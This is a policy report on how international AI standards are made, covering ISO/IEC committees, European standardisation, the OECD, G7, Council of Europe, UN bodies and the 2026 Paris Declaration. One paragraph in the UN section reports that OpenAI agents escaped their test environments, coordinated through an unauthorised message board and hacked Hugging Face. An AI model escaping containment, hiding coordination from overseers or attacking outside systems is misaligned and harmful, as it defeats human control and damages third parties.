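ISO and IEC have one member per country, called a national body. Some national bodies are government agencies and others are private associations. ISO and IEC handle information technology in a joint committee, JTC 1, and its subcommittee 42 (SC 42) has covered AI since 2017.

Each national body chooses whether to be a participating or an observing member of a committee. Participating members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, while observing members may attend and comment. Under the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), participating members and some outside organisations can appoint experts to the working groups that write the drafts, but observing members cannot.

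| Stage | What happens | Usual time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the project, and at least five must name experts (four in small committees) | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | The experts write a text | Not fixed |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment until the chair finds a consensus | 8 weeks for each draft |
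| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote again, with no more technical changes | 6 weeks |

Votes and comments alone take about nine months, however quickly the experts write the text. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the last stage within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as such opposition.

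To pass each of the last two votes, a draft needs the support of at least two thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Suppose 40 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote. If 12 participating members vote against the draft, 70% of the participating members are in favour and 24% of all votes are negative, so it passes. If one of the other national bodies also votes against it, the negative share rises to 26% and the draft fails.

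A group of small countries can block a standard that most large ones want. But a negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a country without an expert to write them cannot effectively oppose a standard.

### The main AI standards in force

SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. By July 2026 it had published 44 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

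| ISO/IEC standard | Subject | What it helps people compare |
|---|---|---|
| 22989 (2022) | Concepts and terms | Whether two documents mean the same thing by a word |
| 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risks | How organisations look for risks and respond to them |
| 42001 (2023) | Management systems | Whether organisations have the required processes |
| 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | How stable a network's output is when its input changes |
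| 12792 (2025) | Transparency | What kinds of information developers disclose |
| 42006 (2025) | Certification bodies | Whether an auditor is fit to certify companies under 42001 |

The standard on terms provides a shared vocabulary (level 1 on the alignment scale), and the one on robustness provides some common test methods (level 3). Companies mention ISO/IEC 42001 most often because it is the only standard in the table that an AI developer can get certified to.

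### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation that develops or uses AI must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities and assess its risks. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, train its staff, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing and reporting concerns. The organisation may leave out a control if it records why.

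A company can follow the standard without telling anyone, but many pay an independent auditor to certify them. The auditor examines documents and interviews staff, and usually returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

Such a certificate is weak evidence of how safe a model is, because the company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer refuses to release any model that completes a simulated cyberattack even once in ten attempts, and another tolerates four successes. Both can hold the certificate if they record their criteria, apply them and review the results. The auditor does not run the simulated attack. Customers can still use the certificate to check whether anyone at the company is responsible for testing, which matters because an organisation with no testing procedures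 is unlikely to find a dangerous fault in time.

The standard has spread across political blocs. National bodies in Australia, Britain, China, Japan and Singapore have adopted it as a national standard. Singapore also has an accreditation programme for it, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint announcement by the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG. This is wider adoption than any bilateral AI text has achieved. But all five countries take part in SC 42, so their adoption does not show whether countries follow a standard they had no part in writing.

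### No standard yet for dangerous capabilities

None of the main standards SC 42 had published by July 2026 describes how to test whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or escape human control. The committee covers data, terminology and management much better than the subjects the American and British institutes test.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that SC 42 had great legitimacy but that most of its members lacked deep technical expertise in AI, and that the institutes had so far played almost no part in its work. The people who knew most about testing frontier models were therefore mostly absent from the meetings of those with the authority to write international standards.

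Singapore has begun to connect the two. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on testing generative AI that builds on its AI Verify software and testing starter kit. The project covers benchmarking, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, and red teaming, in which testers act like attackers to find weaknesses. Singapore says the standard will make results easier to reproduce and compare. It could, for instance, require testers to report the number of attempts and the computing budget, both of which have changed the results of past cyber tests.

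The project is at an early stage. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists it as an approved work item for a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects that are still developing. Under the 36-month rule, SC 42 has until about 2029 to bring it to a final vote. Even then, a general benchmarking method would not specify which cyber tasks to use or what score is too dangerous.

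SC 42 is also drafting ISO/IEC 25870, on the data that a report of an AI incident should contain. The United States and China could use this standard to format the alerts they send through their incident channel. Both countries have held posts in the committee, so neither government would have written the format alone. They would still have to agree on which incidents to report.

### How European bodies take over international texts

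European standards bodies can build on international work. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can write a standard together, with one leading and both voting at the same time, or CEN can adopt a finished ISO text. IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016. When CEN or CENELEC adopts a text, its national members in 34 countries must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

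AI standards have used both routes. SC 42 leads a joint project, ISO/IEC 24970, on how AI systems should log events, which was open for comment until 10 February 2026. ETUC reported that JTC 21, the European committee, proposed to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged and held a public enquiry on it from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Commission had already ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act, so adoption would make it a European standard without a presumption of conformity.

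*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that adopting international texts gives more states a say in European rules but may weaken the influence of Europe's own consumers and small companies. It points out that experts from all over the world write the ISO and IEC texts, so these groups have even less influence on them than they do in JTC 21.

### Joint work with the ITU

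The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes technical standards, mostly for telecommunications. Its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Nearly every government can therefore take part in its work directly, rather than through a national standards body.

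In 2024, ISO, IEC and ITU announced a joint project on AI and the authenticity of images, sound and video. The project published a survey of existing standards and a paper for policymakers in July 2025. At their summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, the three organisations issued a joint statement promising to take more account of human rights and the social effects of technology, include more kinds of people and help countries build expertise. They also exchange lists of new projects, such as the one ISO (2026) circulated for July 2026, which makes it easier to avoid writing the same standard twice.

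This cooperation reduces the risk of fragmentation between the three organisations. But promising to include more people does not fund their time, and the joint work has so far produced no test for dangerous capabilities.

### Who takes part in SC 42

By ITU's count, SC 42 had 31 participating members (those with full rights) at the end of 2020 and 48 in 2025. The hosts of its April 2026 meeting in Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. If all of those bodies were participating members, about a quarter of the participating members were not expected to attend.

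The parent committee, JTC 1, met in São Paulo two weeks later, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for the meeting. Grouping them by region and World Bank income category shows which countries are most represented in the committee that oversees ISO and IEC's work on information technology.

| Region | Participating members | High income | Middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
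| Europe, including Russia | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **20** | **5** | **0** |

The five middle-income countries are Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa. SC 42 has more members and is probably somewhat more varied, but its leadership is similar. People from high-income countries held 15 of the 17 posts in the committee and its working groups on a list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and people from China and South Africa held the other two. According to ISO, an American has chaired SC 42 since it was founded and will do so until the end of 2027. The American national body also provides the secretariat. ISO's rules require chairs and secretariats to act internationally and not for their country,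 but both help to set priorities and deadlines, and the chair judges whether there is a consensus.

China has more influence across ISO and IEC than its single post here suggests. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) found that China had become the most active participant across the two organisations, with 5 to 17 times as many leadership positions in their technical committees as in earlier decades, depending on the measure. Both countries behind the "minimum guardrails" therefore already work in a forum where many other countries have a vote.

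A country's delegation to a standards body can also represent its companies. The American experts on SC 42 come through a national committee whose participants include IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Companies have the technical knowledge and can pay people to attend. Because of their prominence, the American position may be closer to what those companies can agree on than to what the public or the government wants.

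Membership counts also include inactive experts. The Bureau of Indian Standards reviewed which of its experts were still active in SC 42's working groups. Of the first four names in its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, two had confirmed that they would contribute. The other two had once said they would but had not replied since, and one of them had left the organisation he represented. Smaller countries with fewer AI researchers than India are likely to find it even harder to keep experts involved.

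International comparisons can miss who writes the standards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, gives countries credit for being a participating member of SC 42 and for publishing or revising AI standards since 2024. A country would meet the membership criterion whether its experts had written half a standard or none of it. ISO does demote a member that misses two meetings in a row and has no experts in the work, or that fails to vote. This rule keeps committees working, but it can also remove the vote of a country whose only AI expert has changed jobs.

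### Who takes part in JTC 21

Two counts of who sits on the European committee seem to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent experts a questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

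The campaigners' count and the questionnaire could both be right, because a consultant can count as corporate in the first and independent in the second. If 25 of the roughly 78 corporate members in the campaigners' count were consultants who described themselves as independent, reclassifying them would lower the corporate share from 55% to 37%. The questionnaire also relied on people describing their own interests, and those who care about inclusion may have been more likely to answer. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter May 2025* (2025) said the task group would compare its data on nationality, gender and interests with attendance at meetings. Attendance is a better guide to influence than a list of names, but the full results are on a platform that only members of the standards system can use.

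Outsiders cannot establish who writes the standards, because CEN and CENELEC's platform records only which national body appointed each expert. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who else attended or whom those people work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore asked, in its complaint to the Ombudsman, for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, and for consultants to name their clients. The Commission objected that those rules bar people with a conflict of interest and would therefore exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with much of the expertise.

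The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman only suggested more openness, so the campaigners did not secure a requirement to publish names or minutes. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not show that the committee's membership is balanced.

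### What the unions have done about inclusion

EU law gives four organisations special rights in European standardisation, on behalf of consumers, the environment, workers and small companies. In January 2023 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, and Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, set up the task group on inclusiveness. An ETUC representative has chaired it since. After its survey, the task group proposed measures to make the committee more inclusive. Its newsletter had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. The Commission also requires a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have helped groups representing these interests take part. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that JTC 21 has to justify its efforts to find experts in fundamental rights.

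The four organisations can send experts to any working group but cannot vote. They can attach a favourable or unfavourable opinion to a draft for all voters to see, but the opinion does not affect the result. ETUC said at a training event in January 2026 that this right had "limited teeth", according to slides in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026).

According to the same slides, ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to oversee its work on all standards, from face masks to wind turbines, and 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years. To influence the formal votes, it would have to persuade delegations in 34 countries, and it does not have an expert in each. ETUC calls the system "pay to play". Unlike a company that sends an engineer, a union cannot expect to earn the money back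 through sales.

The Commission gives average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, for all their standards work, not just AI. It found that the grants cover most of their costs, but that both organisations still struggle with long projects, a lack of skills and how national bodies are run. ETUC has automatic access to committees in Europe, but not at ISO. SC 42 has accepted it as a liaison organisation, along with Consumers International and Small Business Standards, so it can propose projects and appoint experts there, but again without a vote.

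### Whether taking part changes the text

In June 2025 an ETUC task force reviewed two of JTC 21's drafts and submitted joint comments, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter August 2025* (2025). The committee received many comments on both drafts and held meetings to deal with them. Drafts and minutes are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the unions' comments changed the text. The confidentiality that the campaigners complained about therefore also makes it hard to show that inclusion works.

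The record is clearer for older ISO standards. ISO 45001, the international standard on health and safety at work, failed its 2016 vote because slightly more than a quarter of all votes were negative, even though the required two thirds of participating members supported it. The disputed subjects included the role of workers, which unions and the International Labour Organization had pressed to strengthen. The version ISO published in 2018 requires employers to consult non-managerial workers and involve them in finding hazards. In this case participation produced a stricter text, about two years later than the committee had planned.

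A dispute over Microsoft's file format for documents and spreadsheets ended less well. In 2007 JTC 1 held a fast-track vote on the format, which another standards group had already approved. Several countries became participating members shortly before the vote, and critics accused Microsoft of encouraging them to join. The draft still failed, with support from only 53% of participating members, and national bodies submitted thousands of comments. Delegates then had five days in Geneva to deal with about a thousand proposed responses. They had time to discuss only a minority and decided the rest in a single ballot. The format passed in 2008, and ISO and IEC rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

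All four countries voted, and the revised text included many corrections. But their participation made no difference on the question that mattered most to them, whether the process had been fair. The case also shows that growing membership does not always mean greater inclusion, since countries may join to support one company's proposal.

Newcomers seem to have the most influence when they bring their own draft. Singapore did this with its label for connected devices and is now doing it with its test for generative AI. A country that joins at the enquiry stage can only suggest changes to someone else's text. Writing a first draft takes a laboratory or an agency with time to spare, which is why training matters. At the meeting in April 2026, Singapore and the American national body taught officials from Southeast Asia how to work on AI standards, and ISO held a workshop for standards bodies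 and policymakers from 15 countries. It is too early to say whether any of them will propose a standard.

World Bank researchers argue that developing countries should take an active part in writing standards because the standards then reflect their conditions and more countries adopt them. Storage tests for medicines support the claim about conditions, since the original guideline ignored hot climates until others objected. The claim about adoption is less certain. Bank capital rules spread to more than a hundred countries with almost no participation from developing countries, so participation helps adoption but is not always necessary.

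### Whether wide participation makes standards late or weak

Defenders of small groups object that a committee of dozens of countries will be slow and will agree only on something undemanding. In a rough comparison of speed, two standards on nearly the same subject each took 38 months. SC 42 approved its project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 and published the standard in December 2023. The Commission first requested EN 18286 in May 2023, and it was adopted in July 2026. The European work took no longer even though unions, consumer groups and small companies were more prominent in it and the standard had to satisfy a law that was still changing.

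Both were slow compared with AI development, but the number of participants may not be the main cause. Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that its delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. More participants with that expertise would have helped. But participation also adds time. The group drafting the risk management standard was then working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text.

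The evidence on how participation affects a standard's strictness depends on who is included. Many countries with different laws can most easily agree on a process that each can apply in its own way, and ISO and IEC's guidelines prohibit standards from dealing with legal compliance, to avoid barriers to trade. ISO/IEC 42001 fits that pattern, as does ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility that experts from 99 countries wrote between 2005 and 2010. ISO 26000 gives advice on labour rights and pollution but contains no requirements, so companies can't be certified against it.

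EN 18286 is stricter about harm to people than ISO/IEC 42001, although many more groups from outside government, including unions and consumer groups, took part in writing it. The AI Act is probably a bigger reason for this than the unions' participation, because the Commission would have rejected a weaker text. Still, the comparison suggests that including more interests doesn't always weaken a standard. A committee that includes many states may produce a weaker standard because each state wants to keep its own laws, whereas unions and consumer groups usually join to ask for more protection.

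## The UN, the OECD and regional organisations

Engineers and company experts write most ISO standards, but diplomats and civil servants write the AI texts of the United Nations (UN), the OECD and regional organisations. These texts affect technical standards because they settle how governments define AI, which risks governments recognise and whose consent they seek.

| Body | Who belongs | Main work on AI | Highest level of alignment |
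|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries; others can adopt its AI principles | Principles and a definition of an AI system | 1, shared vocabulary |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | A code of conduct and a reporting framework for developers | 1, with common questions |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join its AI treaty | A treaty and a method for assessing risks | 1, with general duties for countries that ratify |
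| ASEAN | 11 Southeast Asian states | Two voluntary guides and a safety network | 1 |
| African Union | 55 African states | A continental strategy | Shared priorities, and level 1 in part |
| UN | 193 states | Resolutions, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | 1, in part |

### The OECD's definition of AI

OECD members adopted AI principles in 2019. Within weeks, the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are among the countries outside the OECD that have since adopted its principles.

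The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more effect on law than its principles have. The November 2023 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that may affect physical or virtual environments. OECD members added "content" to cover models that generate text and images.

Legislators elsewhere then used nearly the same words as the OECD's definition of an AI system. The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty and California's SB 53 all describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and South Korea's law has most of the same elements. This is the clearest case in AI of governments adopting a shared vocabulary they had no part in writing.

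Few countries had an AI law in 2019, so most could adopt the OECD's definition without replacing one of their own. Copying it also made compliance easier for companies that sell abroad.

Regulators can still interpret the same definition differently. Suppose a bank estimates the risk of each loan with a simple statistical formula fitted to past loans. One regulator might say that the formula infers its outputs from data and is therefore AI, while another might call it ordinary statistics. The European Commission published guidelines in February 2025 to settle such cases for the AI Act, and it excluded some basic prediction methods from the definition. Regulators in Seoul or Sacramento do not have to follow those guidelines. The definition also determines only which systems a law covers, and does not help measure whether any of them is dangerous.

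### What companies reported to the G7

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's leadership in 2023. That October they published a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations. About 50 countries later joined a group that supports the process.

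In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for developers to show how they apply the code. It is a questionnaire on seven subjects, including how a company identifies risks, manages them and assigns responsibility for them. The first 20 organisations published their answers that spring. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a private school in South Korea.

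These reports are hard to compare, partly because the organisations do such different things, but mainly because they answer in prose. If the questionnaire asks two developers how they test for cyber risks, one might say that outside experts attack every model before release, and the other that it runs 200 hacking tasks and sends the results to its board. Both have answered fully, but a reader cannot tell which model is more capable of a cyberattack, or even whether the companies tested for the same thing. The OECD publishes the answers without checking or scoring them.

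The framework aligns the questions, so a company can prepare one account of its practices for readers in many countries. It would be much more useful if it included a few numerical questions, such as the number of attempts and the computing budget. Both affect scores, and a company could report them without revealing anything dangerous.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and risk method

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its 46 members negotiated a treaty on AI with the EU and 11 non-member states, including Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States, and opened it for signature in September 2024. Civil society organisations could follow the full meetings and comment. But from early 2023, only states that might join the treaty took part in the group that drafted it, so the process was fairly open to governments but much less so to anyone else.

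Signing the treaty only signals support. It takes effect once five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Ratification usually requires a vote in parliament. More than a dozen parties, including the EU, the UK and the US, signed within a year, but none ratified it in that time. The US signed under Joe Biden, and its ratification looks unlikely under a government that opposes global rules for AI.

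Countries that ratify must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have a way to assess and reduce risks. These shared duties are very general. Each country may decide whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with companies by "other appropriate measures", and national security is exempt. Two countries could both comply even if one bans a product and the other allows it.

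A committee of the Council of Europe filled in some of the detail in November 2024, when it adopted a risk method called HUDERIA. The method is voluntary and has four parts. A welfare office that wanted to use AI to look for benefit fraud would apply them roughly like this:

1. It would describe the system, the setting and the people it could affect, and decide whether the risks justify a full assessment.
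2. It would consult those people, such as families who live on benefits.
3. It would judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is.
4. It would plan how to prevent or repair the harm, and review the plan later.

Suppose the office finds that the system would wrongly stop payments to 300 of 10,000 families for two months. An assessor in Norway and another in Japan could follow all four steps, agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the office should go ahead. HUDERIA aligns the procedure more closely than the treaty does, but it contains no test for checking the figure of 300, so it does not reach level 3, common test methods.

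### Southeast Asia and Africa

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and a second guide on generative AI in January 2025. Both are voluntary and written mainly for companies and officials. The first has seven principles and a template for assessing risks. It closely follows an earlier national framework from Singapore, which had the staff and money to write one. Most of the regional text thus came from one member, much as much of the Network's guide later came from British and American tools.

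ASEAN's guides gave the region common terms but have not kept national laws aligned. Vietnam has since passed a binding law, while Singapore still relies mostly on voluntary testing. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders backed an AI safety network for the region. Singapore also belongs to the ten-member Network, so it could pass on test methods to neighbours that are not members, though ASEAN's documents do not oblige any ASEAN country to use them.

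The African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy, which runs from 2025 to 2030 and prioritises development, in July 2024. In it, the Union asks governments to use AI in farming, health and education, to build up data, computing power and skills, and to write national strategies and rules that limit harm. The strategy contains no test method or threshold, which is unsurprising because few African governments have a laboratory that could run the tests.

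A common strategy can also give the 55 governments more influence, because they are harder to ignore when they agree on priorities than when they negotiate separately. For example, Kenya is the Network's only African member, and the others would have more reason to listen if it presented a shared African position on testing in African languages, though the strategy doesn't give it that role.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

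The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe AI in March 2024. The United States proposed it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Both resolutions passed without a vote, and both were general enough for rivals to support.

Natorski found the same three ideas in AI documents from the UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and in the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of 2025 also refers to AI's "transformative potential". Governments have therefore widely aligned how they talk about AI, but statements that balance opportunities against risks give developers no guidance on what to do.

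In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who do not represent their governments. It summarises research but may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all UN members can compare policies, but it cannot issue binding rules. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

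The panel has already shown how it could help countries that cannot test models themselves. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The panel published a brief on the incident as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments in countries such as Liberia and Paraguay could read the same account as the US government.

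If the panel used terms such as "incident" and "loss of control" consistently, it could also give governments the shared vocabulary that the US-China statements lack. But the panel has no laboratory, so its briefs depend on what developers and national institutes disclose.

Lack of interest in AI is no longer the obstacle to wider participation. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University noted that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

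### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and called the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every UN member, but China, France, Russia, the UK and the US can each veto them.

The heads of three AI companies spoke, along with Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records what each of them proposed:

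| Speaker | What he asked governments for |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and fast systems for classifying and reporting incidents |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common global standards for testing for misuse and loss of control |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for disclosing incidents, such as compulsory sharing of full records of what an agent did |
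| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |

Bengio's definition would align vocabulary (level 1), and the standards Altman and Amodei want would align test methods (level 3). Amodei's verification proposal goes further, because it would require one state to be able to rely on evidence about a model in another state. None of the four named a score at which a government should stop a release.

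Common standards would benefit the companies as well as the public. A single test would cost them less than a different one in every market, and it would bind competitors that now spend less on safety. Companies with large research teams would also find a demanding test easier to pass than smaller ones would. These benefits are a reason for somebody other than the companies to write the tests, but they do not make the companies' request insincere. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman himself said "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions.

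The two countries that develop the most capable models took opposing positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concern about losing control of AI was no reason to pause its development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a technological "clique" and making other countries take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said every country should be able to choose AI technology as it sees fit, and promoted open-source models, which many Chinese companies release.

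Both positions leave some room for common tests. Kratsios objected to governance structures, but his government still takes part in the Network, which only develops methods of measurement. China wants wide participation, but freedom to choose one's technology is hard to reconcile with a rule that every country must restrict the same models. The two countries could conceivably accept a test that leaves all decisions to national governments. They would find it much harder to agree on a common threshold or an institution to enforce it.

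Other members disagreed about the forum. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged countries to write rules together in the UN. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments, inclusive and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Such a dialogue would include many more states than the Network does but leave out the companies and researchers who know how to test models. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes China, the EU and the United States, so agreement there would cover every market large enough to sustain a rival standard.

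### From the Call for Control to the Paris Declaration

Two days before the Security Council met, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At its launch, it had the support of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries a day later. The supporters included Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye, but not China, France, the UK or the US.

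They asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to develop and coordinate common standards, and to ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is the most ambitious of the recent texts because it looks towards common thresholds (level 5), but its supporters made no commitments themselves.

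The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 contains actual promises, and companies as well as governments signed it. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the discussions at the opening of the Paris Peace Forum. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
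- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has only six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also has ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society bodies, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French government's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add "verification", but the Canadian text does not. The difference matters because verification means checking whether others keep their promises.

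Read closely, each main promise has an opening in it:

| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards | Who will write the standards, and by when |
| Results | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive, and what the repository must contain |
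| Compliance | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Which standards, and what counts as a pass |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support it | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models within their control, including during training | When they must do so |
| Incidents | To share information and set up early warning systems | How to classify incidents, and whether a new mechanism is needed |

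The promise on results is the most concrete. Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes each test the same model on hacking tasks, and one reports a success rate of 30% while the other reports 60%. A standard format would also require them to state the tasks, the number of attempts, the amount of computing allowed and whether safeguards were on. A reader in Freetown could then see, for example, that the Japanese test allowed ten times as much computing, and would not conclude that one institute had made a mistake. The format would show why the scores differ, but making them comparable would require a common test method.

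The promise on compliance lets each country set its own thresholds. The phrase "set or recognise" in effect also lets a government rely on another's standard. Sierra Leone could recognise a British cyber test without writing its own, and the declaration would then commit the companies that signed it to comply. The declaration doesn't oblige any government to recognise another's standard, so it stops short of level 4, mutual acceptance of results.

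The signatories say the Network can make methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. Five of the nine signatory governments are not members of it. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU, but Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone have no representation in the group whose role they endorsed. Six of the Network's ten members, including the EU, Kenya and Singapore, had not signed by 10 November.

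China and the United States did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta also stayed out. The signatures of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI partly make up for the US government's absence, because these companies can open their models to outside testers without the government's signature. No Chinese developer signed, so the declaration does not bring the makers of models such as Kimi K3 into a common system.

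CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared risk limits. Both points are fair. The signatories created no body to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking a promise. As of early December, they do not appear to have published the common format or opened the repository, though four weeks is a short time for technical work. The format is the easiest part of the declaration to deliver, so whether they publish it will be a good early sign of whether they intend to deliver the rest.

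### Counting the countries left out

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI produced the best-known count of exclusion in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It took seven initiatives on AI governance from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN members had taken part in each:

- the OECD's AI principles
- the G20's AI principles
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries
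- a G7 ministers' statement
- the declarations of the AI summits in Britain (2023) and South Korea (2024)

Only seven countries had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. Another 118 countries had taken part in none.

The figure of 118 describes 2024, and every UN member can now join the Global Dialogue. Smaller coalitions have widened much less. Adding the Call for Control at its launch and the Paris Declaration to the seven initiatives, with nothing else changed, would remove only Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Sierra Leone from the count, leaving 115.

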